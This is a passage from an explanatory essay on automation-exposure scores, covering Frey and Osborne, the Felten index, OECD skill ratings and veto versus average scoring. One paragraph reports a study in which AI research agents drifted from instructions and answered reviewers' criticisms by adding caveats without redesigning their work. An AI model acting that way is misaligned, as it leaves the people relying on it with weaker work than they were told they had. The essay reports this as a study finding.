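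The paradox itself may not be true. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, argues in AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that nobody has ever tested it. A test would need a sample drawn from all tasks, and the tasks researchers like to discuss are a biased selection. Many tasks are easy for both people and computers, such as playing tic-tac-toe or telling how bright an image is. Others, such as predicting stock prices or picking hit songs, are hard for both. AI researchers find neither kind interesting, and if they leave both out, then among the remaining tasks, those that are harder for people will be easier for machines, whether or not that is true of tasks in general. Narayanan also notes that people cited computer vision as an example of the paradox until performance rose sharply around 2012.

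The third premise can still hold despite this criticism, because it requires only that human skill requirements be an unreliable guide to what machines find difficult, not that machine difficulty be the reverse of human difficulty. Narayanan's own argument mostly supports this weaker claim. He argues that for decades AI systems have reasoned well in closed domains, such as chess, where someone has specified all the rules, and much less well in open ones, such as law. If he is right, a single rating for how well machines replicate "reasoning" will be too low for closed domains and too high for open ones. Erdil is more favorable to using skills as a guide. He rejects the view that human and machine difficulty are unrelated, and thinks that comparisons with the brain are useful precisely for tasks that machines cannot yet do at all.

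### Making the task smaller

People can also change the task to suit the machine. In October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in which an AI system writes first prescriptions for acne. According to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), adult patients fill in a questionnaire and scan their faces from five angles with a phone. The app produces a treatment plan and, if appropriate, a prescription within 10 to 15 minutes.

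A dermatologist who treats acne questions the patient, examines the skin, notices an unrelated mole, and chooses from all available drugs. The company removed most of this from the machine's version of the task. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) reports that the system can choose only from preapproved treatments, cannot prescribe oral drugs, and does not handle severe acne. A questionnaire gives it structured answers, so it needs no interviewing skill. Physicians approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, then review cases after the fact, and finally check only a sample. The program can move to a later stage only if it meets safety targets, including 95 percent agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events.

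Nolla Health chose acne because it is well understood and low risk. Utah had earlier let another company, Doctronic, automate prescription renewals. There too, the state limited the work to cases that the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* calls "routine, guideline-based."

A defender of skill-based scores could reasonably reply that the narrowed task also requires fewer skills from a person, since a nurse with a flowchart could probably choose among a few creams. So *s(i)* has changed along with α_K(i), and the condition can still hold. But this reply helps only if the researcher knows about the narrowed task. A skill-based score for dermatologists uses the skills they need for their work as it is now organized, so it doesn't show whether a company can separate out a simple part and leave the rest to people. That depends on whether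 the easy cases are easy to recognize, whether a short list of treatments covers them, and what happens to the patients the system gets wrong.

A conventional task-based score can also miss tasks that a machine can do only in part. O*NET's task statements are broad, and a rater asked whether a machine can "prescribe medication" may answer no because it cannot do the whole task, without ever being asked about the part it can do. The example supports looking at tasks, but in finer detail than most databases allow.

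### When a person is cheaper

When a worker and a machine can both do a task, the cheaper one does it. Nissan therefore planned to use fewer robots at its plant in Chennai, India, than at its plant in Oppama, Japan. The New York Times reported in 2008 that wages in India were about a tenth of those in Japan.

Suppose a robot makes a weld for 40 cents in either country, and a worker makes 20 welds an hour but earns $20 an hour in Japan and $2 in India. Labor then costs $1.00 per weld in Japan and 10 cents in India, so the Japanese plant uses the robot and the Indian plant hires the worker. The plants choose differently because wages differ, even though the robots, the task and the workers' skills are the same.

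Welding is equally automatable in Nissan's Oppama and Chennai plants, so α_K(i) has the same value in both. The plants differ in whether automating it is profitable, which a task-based score cannot show any better than a skill-based one. The case is therefore not evidence against skill-based scores in particular, although people sometimes use it that way. It shows that we cannot conclude a machine will do a task just because it can, without also considering wages.

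### Proofs and open questions

In 2026 AI systems succeeded at some research that few people can do and failed at some that graduate students attempt every year. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's AI model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) in the newsletter Understanding AI. They released the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

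A few months earlier, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents the central questions of two machine-learning papers that were not yet public. The agents had six days, $3,000 of credit for running the model, and computing power for experiments. The papers' authors then graded the agents' work as if it had been submitted to a conference. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the graders rejected both of their papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had begun with ideas close to the human researchers', then dismissed them after testing them on small or artificial datasets. They spent less than half of their credit. When automated reviewers pointed out weaknesses, the agents added caveats instead of redesigning the study.

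The sample was only two papers, and the graders knew a machine had written what they were reading. Narayanan was one of the study's researchers, so the study is not independent support for his view of reasoning. But the verdicts were clear, and a second run on one of the papers, with a different model and different software, failed in nearly all the same ways.

One explanation is that some tasks are checkable, meaning that a person or program can easily and reliably tell whether the output is right, as Lean does for proofs. Checking raises α_K(i) because developers can train a system on millions of attempts and reward the ones that pass, and because the system can discard its failures at work before anyone relies on them. No comparable check exists for whether a research question is worth asking or whether the evidence is strong enough to answer it. Kirgis and colleagues point out that most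 of the impressive results in automated AI research, including several in which agents beat human experts, come from tasks where a program scores the answer.

Whether a program can score the result is a property of the task, and it distinguishes proving theorems from doing research in machine learning fairly well. A list of skills such as mathematics, critical thinking and deductive reasoning would not distinguish them, because people need these skills for both.

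Being able to check results does not explain everything, though. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports on a test in which agents tried to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. Anyone could measure how much a new method improved performance, yet the best attempt achieved only 15 percent of the human method's gain, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. Prime Intellect, an AI company, likewise found that none of its agents produced a fundamentally new method on a research task with a score to improve. These checks may well be slower, costlier and noisier than a proof checker, but even a fast and exact check only shows whether an idea worked, and the agent still has to think of the idea.

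A rival reading is that the two kinds of work simply need different skills. Kirgis and colleagues list five recurring failures: poor judgment about what is publishable, uncreative responses to problems, trouble abandoning dead ends, poor awareness of resources, and drifting from instructions. These read like a list of skills the agents lack. Prime Intellect's models also differed in what sound like skills, namely how they chose experiments, how carefully they carried them out and how they interpreted noisy results. The Riemann proof fits this reading to some extent too. Alpöge described guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line," as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), so some of the judgment may have been human.

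These failures don't mean that AI contributes little to research. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarizes an assessment by the evaluation group METR, which found that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the speed-up, with wide uncertainty, to AI's own work on AI. Both explanations are consistent with this if people still choose the questions and machines do much of the work that follows.

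The two readings lead to different predictions. If the agents lack judgment as a general skill, they should show poor judgment in checkable work too, for instance by persisting with hopeless lines of proof. If checkability matters instead, the same agent should promptly give up a failed approach when a checker rejects it and persist with one when nothing does. The 2026 results don't settle which reading is right. They suggest that checkability better explains where machines have succeeded, while missing skills better explain why agents did badly even when a program could score them.

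However, the skill reading supports a skill-based score only if someone can rate the skill in advance. "Research judgment" explains the failures very well, but mainly because people identified it from the tasks the agents failed. A rater working from O*NET's list would have had to decide how well machines replicate judgment or originality in general, then apply that one rating to both proving a theorem and designing a study.

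## How are automation scores built from skills?

The simplest skill-based score needs a rating of how well machines replicate each skill. These ratings are hard to produce, so researchers have found several ways around the problem. Some labelled whole occupations and used an algorithm to find which skills distinguish the automatable ones. Others asked online gig workers which human abilities an AI application could be used for, or asked AI experts about each skill. The best-known scores of this kind date from 2013 to 2022, so their ratings describe machines much weaker than today's. Their designs are still in use, though, and readers need to know a score's design to understand its headline numbers.

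### Extending 70 judgments to 702 occupations

Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, started from the task model. Autor, Levy and Murnane had expected computers to replace people only in routine tasks. Frey and Osborne thought that machine learning had removed this limit. Given enough data, they argued, engineers could already automate almost any task that did not run into one of three bottlenecks: perception and manipulation, creative intelligence, and social intelligence. They wrote output as

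$$Q = (L_S + C)^{1-\beta}\, L_{NS}^{\beta}, \qquad L_{NS} = \sum_i \left(L_{PM,i} + L_{C,i} + L_{SI,i}\right).$$

*L_S* is labor in tasks that computers can do, *C* is computer capital, and *L_NS* is labor in the three kinds of bottleneck task. Because *C* is added to *L_S*, computers can completely replace people in the first group of tasks, but they cannot replace *L_NS*, and output falls to zero without it.

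The bottlenecks in these equations are kinds of task. O*NET does not record how much of an occupation's work consists of such tasks, so Frey and Osborne turned their theory about tasks into a skill-based score by using nine O*NET variables, most of them skills or abilities, as indicators.

They worked with a group of machine-learning researchers to label 70 occupations from their O*NET task lists and job descriptions, and did not rate machines on any of the nine variables. For each occupation, they asked whether state-of-the-art computer-controlled equipment could do the job's tasks, given enough data. An occupation got a 1 only if they thought machines could do all of its tasks, allowing for some simplification, and otherwise it got a 0. An occupation with 19 automatable tasks out of 20 therefore got the same label as an occupation with none. So this skill-based score rests on judgments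 about tasks and uses skills to extend them to the 632 occupations that nobody labelled.

The nine variables come from several parts of O*NET. For most of them, Frey and Osborne used the level rating, because O*NET ties each level to an example of what a worker must be able to do. For manual dexterity, a low level is screwing a bulb into a socket, a medium level is packing oranges into crates as quickly as possible, and a high level is performing open-heart surgery. The last three columns of the table give each variable's average for occupations at low, medium and high risk, based on the finished score.

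| Bottleneck | Variable | Type of O*NET entry | Low risk | Medium risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception and manipulation | Finger dexterity | Ability | 36 | 39 | 40 |
| | Manual dexterity | Ability | 22 | 34 | 36 |
| | Cramped work space, awkward positions | Working conditions | 19 | 37 | 31 |
| Creative intelligence | Originality | Ability | 51 | 35 | 32 |
| | Fine arts | Knowledge | 12 | 3.5 | 1.3 |
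| Social intelligence | Social perceptiveness | Skill | 51 | 41 | 37 |
| | Negotiation | Skill | 44 | 33 | 30 |
| | Persuasion | Skill | 48 | 35 | 32 |
| | Assisting and caring for others | Work activity | 48 | 41 | 34 |

An algorithm called a Gaussian process classifier learned from the 70 labels how the nine variables related to automatability. It gives each occupation a hidden value *f* and converts this into a probability:

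$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-f}}$$

An occupation's *f* depends on the labels of the occupations that resemble it. If *x* and *x′* are the lists of nine numbers for two occupations, the classifier measures their resemblance by

$$\kappa(x, x') \propto \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x - x' \rVert^2}{2\ell^2}\right),$$

which is largest when the lists are identical and shrinks toward zero as they diverge. The constant ℓ sets how quickly it shrinks. An occupation that closely resembles several with a label of 1 gets a probability near 1. An occupation unlike any of the 70 gets about 0.5, because the classifier assumes even odds where it has no information. A middling score can therefore mean that the evidence is mixed or that there is hardly any.

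This method is more flexible than a weighted sum because it can let one variable matter only when another is high. Frey and Osborne tested it on 100 random splits of the labelled occupations, each time training the classifier on one half and having it predict the labels of the other. On average, it ranked a randomly chosen "automatable" occupation above a randomly chosen "not automatable" one about 89 percent of the time, compared with 83 percent for a standard model built on a weighted sum and 50 percent for guessing.

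The result supports the idea that a few skill variables can predict the judgments people make from reading task lists. But the test compared the classifier with Frey and Osborne's own labels, so it could not show whether those labels were right. They had also labelled only the occupations they felt most confident about. That probably reduced mistakes in the labels, but it made the test easier than scoring the 632 occupations they had left unlabelled, which was the classifier's purpose.

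The averages in the table also fit the theory only partly. Low-risk occupations do require far more originality, persuasion and negotiation than high-risk ones. But high-risk occupations require more dexterity than low-risk ones, although Frey and Osborne had chosen dexterity as a bottleneck. They expected problems of perception and manipulation to hold back automation mainly in medium-risk occupations such as repair work. Yet the medium-risk group's dexterity averages are slightly below those of the high-risk group, and only its average for cramped work spaces is higher. In practice, most of the protection from automation seems to have come from creative and social requirements.

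### What the 47 percent counts

Frey and Osborne called an occupation high risk if its estimated probability of automation was above 0.7 and low risk if it was below 0.3. By this rule, 47 percent of American employment was at high risk, 19 percent at medium risk and 33 percent at low risk. Their data covered about 138 million jobs, so roughly 65 million were at high risk.

The 0.7 is the estimated probability that machines could do the whole job, not the share of the job they can do. The method doesn't require the cutoff to be 0.7, and moving it would change the 47 percent figure. Even if every probability were exactly right, about three in ten of the occupations just above the cutoff would turn out not to be fully automatable, but the 47 percent includes everyone who works in them.

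The period the scores cover is also vague. The labelling question was about equipment that existed at the time, but Frey and Osborne describe the high-risk jobs as automatable "perhaps over the next decade or two". They also suggest reading the probabilities as a rough timeline, with the highest-scoring occupations being automated first. But the probabilities estimate whether a job could be automated with existing equipment, and the classifier had no data on when jobs would be automated.

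They did not forecast how many jobs would be lost. They left out future wages, regulation and public resistance, and did not count cases in which machines take over some tasks and free workers for others. More than a decade later, *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) found that exposure measures in general still ignored economic, legal and social factors.

Some of the technical assumptions are now out of date. Frey and Osborne put most science and engineering work at low risk because it requires creative intelligence, citing, for example, the mathematician's task of extending knowledge in algebra, geometry and logic. AI systems now do some of that work. The classifier learned from labels based on what machines could do in 2013, so its probabilities cannot reflect this change unless someone relabels the 70 occupations. The 2017 journal version still scored 702 occupations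 and put 47 percent of employment at risk.

### Starting from what AI does

*A Method to Link Advances in Artificial Intelligence to Occupational Abilities* (Felten, Raj and Seamans, 2018) starts with advances in AI and links them to jobs. The researchers first used the method to estimate which occupations' descriptions had changed most because of advances in AI between 2010 and 2015, and checked the estimates against the government's 2016 update of those descriptions. In that version, according to Epoch AI's review of automation predictions, they chose which abilities each AI benchmark was relevant to themselves, with advice from computer science PhD students.

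Later versions replaced their judgment with a survey. Green (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and jobs*, describes a version that the OECD used. For each AI application, 200 gig workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk said whether it could be used for a given human ability, for example whether image recognition could be used for near vision. The link between the application and the ability is the share who said yes. To measure past progress, researchers multiplied each link by a score for how far the application had advanced, then added up the products for each ability. Information ordering, memorization and perceptual speed scored near the top, and various kinds of physical strength near the bottom.

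The version that other researchers most often use looks forward. Felten, Raj and Seamans (2021), in *Occupational, industry, and geographic exposure to artificial intelligence*, chose ten applications for which the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights nonprofit, had recorded progress since 2010:

- abstract strategy games and real-time video games
- image recognition, image generation and answering questions about images
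- reading comprehension, language modeling and translation
- speech recognition and recognizing musical instruments

They linked these to O*NET's 52 abilities and left out its skills. If *x_ij* is the crowd's link between application *i* and ability *j*, on a scale from 0 to 1, the exposure of the ability is

$$A_j = \sum_{i=1}^{10} x_{ij}.$$

If half of the possible connection were present for every application, an ability would score 5. The score for occupation *k*, which Felten and colleagues call its AI Occupational Exposure, is then a weighted average:

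$$\text{AIOE}_k = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{52} A_j\, L_{jk}\, I_{jk}}{\sum_{j=1}^{52} L_{jk}\, I_{jk}}$$

*L* and *I* are O*NET's level and importance ratings for the ability, each divided by the maximum of its scale. For chief executives, oral comprehension has an importance of 4.5 out of 5 and a level of 4.88 out of 7, so its weight is 0.90 × 0.70, or about 0.63. Static strength has a level of 0, so its weight is 0. Finally, Felten and colleagues rescale the scores across occupations to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so a negative score means below-average exposure.

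Dividing by the weights has a large effect. Without it, surgeons ranked third and physicists fourth, both more than three standard deviations above the mean, because occupations that require many abilities get large totals. With it, physicists were still 1.35 standard deviations above the mean, in 61st place, but surgeons fell to 387th out of 774 occupations, just below the average, because they need physical, sensory and coordination abilities as well as cognitive ones.

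Genetic counselors, financial examiners and actuaries had the highest scores. Judges, accountants and clinical psychologists were also in the top twenty. Dancers had the lowest, and roofers, bricklayers and fitness trainers were not far above them. Small differences in the mix of abilities can affect scores even among office jobs. Cognitive abilities make up 80 percent of the weighted requirements for both accountants and mathematical technicians, yet accountants are at the 99th percentile of exposure and mathematical technicians at the 68th. The rest of the accountant's abilities are mostly sensory, and survey respondents linked sensory abilities more closely to AI than physical abilities.

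In the survey that Green describes, an *x* of 0.5 meant that half of the respondents saw a use for the application, not that AI replicates half of an ability. Respondents did not have to say how well the application would work. Felten and colleagues found that the links stayed consistent when they kept only respondents with graduate degrees or with degrees in computer science or engineering. They also found that employers asked for more AI skills when advertising jobs in occupations with higher scores. These checks make the ranking more believable, but an employer who wants AI skills may be looking for someone to build or operate the technology, so the advertisements do not show what machines can do.

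Leaving out some of the applications barely changed the ranking. This is reassuring about the equal weights, which might otherwise seem odd because they count chess-like games as much as language modeling. The ranking is stable because all ten applications are linked most strongly to cognitive and sensory abilities. They therefore provide much less than ten separate pieces of evidence, and to a large extent the index ranks occupations by how much cognitive work they involve relative to physical work.

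Felten and colleagues say that their index does not show whether AI will replace workers or help them. This explains how financial managers and management analysts can be among its twenty most exposed occupations even though Frey and Osborne placed most management, business and finance occupations at low risk. AI can be relevant to most of what financial managers do without being able to do their whole job.

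### Later uses of the Felten index

Language models improved rapidly soon after the index appeared. In 2023 Felten, Raj and Seamans published versions that counted only language modeling or only image generation. Telemarketers ranked first for language modeling and interior designers for image generation. Neither occupation was in the original top twenty. The formula works with a single application, so the researchers could leave the crowd's links and the O*NET weights unchanged.

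The original index is still in use too. In *AI and Jobs* (2025), the Economic Innovation Group, an American research organization, compared five measures of exposure and used the Felten index to list the most and least exposed occupations. O*NET's *AI Impact Review*, which covers research up to 2026, includes the index among work that draws on O*NET data.

*Workers' AI exposure across development* (2025) made a more substantial revision. The original gives everyone in an occupation the same score, whatever country they work in. The revision uses a regression to link O*NET's ability requirements to the tasks that individual workers reported in PIAAC, an international survey of adult skills, so two clerks in different countries can receive different scores if they do different work. The researchers used further regressions to fill in countries without survey data, and estimated exposure for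 108 countries with about 89 percent of the world's employment. They still based exposure on abilities, but they needed task data to make it vary between workers in the same occupation.

### Asking experts about each skill

Lassébie and Quintini used the most direct method, asking AI experts to rate each of about 100 skills and abilities. The experts came from different fields of AI research and also helped design the survey. They did not have to decide whether any occupation was automatable, and nobody had to guess which AI applications might be relevant to a skill.

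In outline, this gives two numbers for an occupation:

$$h_k = \frac{\text{required skills that are highly automatable}}{\text{all required skills}}, \qquad b_k = \frac{\text{required skills that are bottlenecks}}{\text{all required skills}}$$

The share of highly automatable skills and the share of bottlenecks can together distinguish jobs that have the same average rating. Suppose two jobs each require ten skills, rated from 0 to 1. In the first job, every skill is rated 0.5. In the second, five skills are rated 1 and five are rated 0. Both jobs average 0.5, but the first has no highly automatable skills and no bottlenecks, while in the second, half the skills are highly automatable and half are bottlenecks. A firm might use technology to assist with everything in the first job, and reorganize the second so that people do only part of it.

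*What skills and abilities can automation technologies replicate* reports that technology could by then automate several high-level cognitive skills, but that high-skilled occupations were still less at risk than others. The two shares help explain these findings, which might otherwise seem inconsistent. High-skilled occupations also required many bottleneck skills, so progress in automating some skills did not put them at the top of the ranking.

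In this research, "high risk" is a relative term for occupations in which 18 to 27 percent of skills are highly automatable. The remaining skills are not necessarily bottlenecks, since a skill can fall between the two categories. Frey and Osborne counted an occupation as high risk only if their classifier rated it as probably automatable in full.

Two figures of 27 percent are also easy to confuse. One is the top of the range just given, which refers to skills within an occupation. The other, from the OECD's *Employment Outlook*, is the share of jobs across OECD countries that are in high-risk occupations, counting all automation technologies. BusinessLIVE's *OECD says AI 'revolution' likely to disrupt labour markets* (2023) reported that these were jobs using more than 25 of the 100 skills and abilities that AI experts thought easy to automate. That cut-off is hard to reconcile with the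 earlier range, which starts at 18 percent, because an occupation that uses more than 25 such skills, out of about 100 in total, must have a share above 25 percent.

The experts gave their ratings no later than 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in November of that year. The design would be fairly easy to update, because a new panel could rate the same 100 skills. But if many skills lie just below the cutoff for "highly automatable", a modest improvement in AI could sharply raise an occupation's share of such skills, while an equal improvement elsewhere on the scale would leave it unchanged.

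### Veto or average?

A bottleneck skill can affect a score in two quite different ways. It can act as a veto, so that machines cannot take over an occupation that requires the skill, however good they are at everything else. Or it can be one low entry in an average, which strong entries elsewhere can outweigh. The average is the weighted sum *S_k* that defines a simple skill-based score. With the same machine ratings *c_j*, the veto is

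$$\text{Veto}_k = \min_{j \in R_k} c_j ,$$

where *R_k* is the set of skills that occupation *k* cannot do without.

Take the bookkeeping clerk's importance figures for mathematics (60), reading comprehension (56) and service orientation (47), and suppose that the job requires all three. With invented ratings for the machine, the rules give these scores:

| Mathematics and reading | Service orientation | Average | Veto |
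|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.10 |
| 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.50 |

When the machine masters mathematics and reading, the average nearly doubles and the veto score does not change. When it then improves at service orientation, the average rises only a little, but the veto score jumps from 0.10 to 0.50. An average should therefore show exposure growing with every advance in AI, while a veto score may stay flat through years of progress and then rise for many occupations at once after a single breakthrough.

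Frey and Osborne expected the second pattern. They predicted a first wave of automation in transport, office support and production, then a "technological plateau", and a second wave once engineers had overcome the creative and social bottlenecks. Their labels also follow a veto rule, since one task that machines could not do was enough for a 0. But the classifier does not apply this rule strictly. It learned a smooth relationship from the labelled examples, so a supposed bottleneck such as dexterity could turn out to lower an occupation's score very little.

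The Felten index is purely an average. Surgeons score lower than physicists because surgery also requires physical abilities, which lower their average. The index involves no judgment about whether a machine could operate on a patient. If surgeons stopped needing physical strength, their exposure would rise even if AI had not changed. Averaging suits Felten and colleagues' aim of measuring how relevant AI is to a job, but it is a poor test of whether the job could be done without people.

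Lassébie and Quintini's shares fall between the two. They count bottlenecks separately, so high scores on other skills cannot hide them, but each bottleneck still counts as only one skill. In an occupation that requires 50 skills, it makes up 2 percent of the total, even if the work would stop without it. Lassébie and Quintini treat bottlenecks more like a veto when they conclude that the most exposed jobs will not disappear, reasoning that people will still be needed because machines lack much of what those jobs require.

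Which rule is better depends on how much of the work needs the bottleneck skill. If bookkeepers need service orientation only when suppliers call, a firm could automate the ledger and keep someone to answer the phone, and a veto on the whole occupation would miss that possibility. If they need it in nearly everything they do, the average of 0.74 is far too high. O*NET's single rating of 47 for service orientation would be the same in both cases.

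## How can a skill-based score misstate an occupation's exposure?

Two invented occupations, A and B, each consist of ten tasks that take equal time. Both occupations require the same five skills, all equally important, and machines have four of them. Only two tasks in occupation A need the fifth skill, which machines lack, while all ten tasks in occupation B need it.

An average of the skills gives both occupations a score of 80 percent, because machines have four of the five skills. A veto gives both 0 percent, because both require a skill that machines lack. Checking the tasks one at a time gives 80 percent for A and 0 percent for B, assuming that a machine can do a task if it has every skill the task needs.

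Now suppose engineers find a way to do five of B's tasks without the missing skill, much as airlines replaced the conversation at the check-in desk with a menu. Machines can then do half of B's tasks. Neither skill-based score changes, since people in B still need the same five skills and machines still have four of them.

| | A | B | B after the new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of skills | 80% | 80% | 80% |
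| Veto | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Share of tasks machines can do | 80% | 0% | 50% |

Every skill rating in the example is correct. Yet the average overstates B's exposure by 80 points before the new method and by 30 points after it, and the veto is right about B at first and then 50 points too low. (The comparison treats the tasks as independent of one another, which real tasks often aren't.)

### Which tasks need the missing skill?

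The average is right about A only by coincidence. Let *v* be the weight of the missing skill in the average and *p* the share of tasks that need it. The average comes to 1 − *v*, while machines can do 1 − *p* of the tasks, so the error is

$$(1 - v) - (1 - p) = p - v .$$

In A both numbers are 0.2. If only one of A's tasks needed the skill, the average would be 10 points too low.

When the list of skills is long, an average over them tends to overstate how much of the work machines could do in the way people do it. The weights must add up to 1, so each of the 52 abilities in the Felten index has a weight of about 2 percent on average. If machines completely lack one such ability, the score drops by only about 2 points, even if one task in ten needs that ability and 10 percent of the work is therefore out of reach. New methods like the one in B err in the opposite direction. They use a veto,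 in which one missing skill brings the score to 0, so any error makes the score too low, provided the ratings are correct.

When machines lack two skills, an occupation's exposure also depends on how much the tasks that need those skills overlap. Suppose three of an occupation's ten tasks need one of the skills and three need the other. Machines can do seven of the tasks if the same three need both skills, but only four if no task needs both. O*NET's ratings would be the same in either case.

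### Importance and level ratings

A skill's importance rating does not show how much of the working week depends on it. A lifeguard has to swim well but may go weeks without a rescue.

Weighting skills by importance can misstate how much of a job software could do. The bookkeeping clerk's ratings are 60 for mathematics and 47 for service orientation. Suppose, ignoring other skills, that a clerk spends 80 percent of the week on figures and 20 percent dealing with suppliers. If software can replicate only mathematics, the score is 60/107, or 0.56, although the software could cover 0.80 of the clerk's time. If it can replicate only service orientation, the score is 0.44 when it should be 0.20. Importance weights therefore understate exposure when software takes over the time-consuming part of a job, and overstate it when software takes over an important part that seldom comes up.

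Task-based scores can have the same fault. Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Nine Raters, One Index*, rate up to 44 work activities and weight each one by how important British workers say it is to their job. Mouchel and colleagues avoided the problem by weighting tasks according to estimated working time, but their results depend on those estimates.

Level ratings can also distort the score. O*NET's examples for each level, from screwing in a light bulb to open-heart surgery, reflect what is easy or hard for people, which may not match what is easy or hard for machines. If a researcher assumes that it does, the score will be too low for work that needs a high level of something easy for machines, such as arithmetic, and too high for work that needs a modest level of something hard for them, such as getting around a cluttered room.

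The error can also depend on the formula. In Frey and Osborne's score, occupations that require a high level of originality are generally rated safer. The Felten index uses the level as a weight, so a higher level counts as more of the ability, with no check on whether AI can reach that level. Survey respondents linked oral comprehension to AI more strongly than most other abilities. Of two otherwise identical jobs, the one with more demanding conversations therefore gets a higher exposure score.

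The OECD's AI Capability Indicators, published in 2025, use a different kind of scale. They cover nine human abilities, including language, creativity, social interaction and object manipulation. Each ability has five levels, with the capabilities that are hardest for AI at the top. The scale describes what AI can do, but someone still has to decide which level a bookkeeper or a surgeon needs.

### Bottlenecks that machines have overcome

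A list of bottleneck skills is a judgment about what machines can't do at one date. If machines acquired the fifth skill in the opening example, they could do every task in both occupations, but a researcher using the old list would still score both occupations at 80 percent, or at 0 under a veto. An outdated list therefore makes scores too low. The error is largest under a veto for an occupation like B, whose correct score would have risen from 0 to 100 percent.

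The obvious example is Frey and Osborne's 2013 list, which put journalists, scientists, software engineers, art directors and architects at low risk because of the creative and social bottlenecks. Ten years later, in *Generative AI and the Future of Work*, they asked whether they had underestimated what machines would soon do. By then, language models were writing essays and code, and Walmart was using AI to negotiate prices with some of its suppliers.

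They kept both bottlenecks but made them narrower. They now thought social intelligence would mainly protect work that people do in person or that depends on a long relationship. They thought more transactional contact would be easier to automate, and expected telemarketers, travel agents and call center operators to vanish. On creativity, they distinguished recombining existing styles, which the new systems did well, from radical novelty, such as *Fountain*, the urinal that Marcel Duchamp presented as art. They doubted that anyone could tell a machine what to optimize if the goal was something entirely new.

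The narrower list is also out of date. Frey and Osborne suggested that the language models of 2023 might already be close to the limit of what such systems could do, and later progress has proved them wrong. The 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis partly fits their view of creativity, since a proof checker defines success exactly, but it fits less well with their idea that these systems only recombine what people have already made.

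By 2026 the creative bottleneck had weakened more than the social one. The ILO's research brief *Workers' exposure to AI* (2026) concludes that the experts of Frey and Osborne's time underestimated generative AI, and notes that newer scores treat writing, analysis and reasoning as highly exposed. *The OECD AI exposure measure* (OECD, 2026) compares what current AI can do with what occupations require in nine cognitive, social and physical domains. AI came closest to meeting the requirements of routine information processing and administrative work, and was furthest from meeting those of occupations that need contextual judgment, an understanding of other people, complex decisions and responsibility.

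InvestmentNews' *OECD maps AI's biggest job risks* puts the gap between AI and the job at 6.4 for community and social service occupations and 5.8 for both legal and educational ones, compared with 2.6 for sales and 2.0 for production. Sales also involves dealing with people, so its small gap agrees with Frey and Osborne's point about transactional contact. A social worker has to understand one family's situation over months, whereas much selling consists of brief exchanges with strangers.

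Responsibility is one of these requirements, but it isn't really a skill. A hospital may want a human anesthesiologist because someone must answer for mistakes, and a more capable machine would not change that. This need for accountability may protect a job for longer than any bottleneck skill, but it affects whether employers adopt the machine, not whether the machine could do the work.

The list of bottlenecks has aged, which may also help explain why old and new scores disagree about which occupations are exposed. According to the ILO, Frey and Osborne's scores have a correlation of −0.56 with wages, so low-paid occupations look most exposed, while the Felten scores have a correlation of +0.54. But the two scores measure different things, so outdated bottlenecks cannot be the whole explanation.

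### Workers in the same occupation

These errors would occur even if everyone in an occupation did the same work. Because their work differs, a single score for the occupation can also put some workers in the wrong category. Suppose half the workers in an occupation have jobs that would score 0.9 and the other half have jobs that would score 0.6. The occupation averages 0.75, so a researcher who counts everything above 0.7 as high risk includes all of the workers, though only half belong there. If the jobs scored 0.8 and 0.4 instead, the average would be 0.6 and the researcher would include none of the workers, though half belong there. Whether the researcher counts too many workers or too few depends on which side of the cutoff the average falls.

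Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016) argued in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* that this problem had greatly inflated Frey and Osborne's estimate of 47 percent. Frey and Osborne gave bookkeeping clerks a 98 percent probability of automation, but in an American survey that asked people about their own jobs, only 24 percent of these clerks did their work with neither group work nor face-to-face contact. Retail salespeople had a 92 percent probability, but only 4 percent worked without either.

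The figures show how much Frey and Osborne's single number leaves out, but they are weaker evidence that the jobs are safe from automation. A clerk who meets a colleague once a week counts as having face-to-face contact, even if software could do everything else. Check-in agents spent nearly the whole day face to face with passengers, yet airlines still installed kiosks. Arntz and colleagues also assumed that interaction is hard to automate, the same assumption behind Frey and Osborne's social bottleneck.

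### Why did 47 percent become 14 and 9?

Frey and Osborne estimated the risk of automation at 47 percent, Arntz and colleagues at 9 percent, and Nedelkoska and Quintini (2018), in *Automation, skills use and training*, at 14 percent. The 9 percent estimate is two years older than the 14 percent one, although people often cite the three as a sequence in which better methods brought the risk down from 47 to 14 to 9 percent. The 47 percent is for the United States, whereas the other two are averages across countries.

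| | Frey and Osborne | Nedelkoska and Quintini | Arntz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What gets a score | Occupations | Individual workers' jobs | Individual workers' jobs |
| Predictors | Nine O*NET variables for the bottlenecks | Ten survey questions matched to the bottlenecks | Survey questions on many tasks, plus education, pay, industry and other characteristics |
| What the model learned from | Labels for 70 occupations | The same labels, applied to Canadian workers | Frey and Osborne's finished scores, applied to American workers |
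| High risk in the United States | 47% | 10% | 9% |
| High risk across countries | No estimate | 14% (32 countries) | 9% (21 countries) |

All three use a cutoff of about 70 percent. For the United States alone, the figures are 47, 10 and 9.

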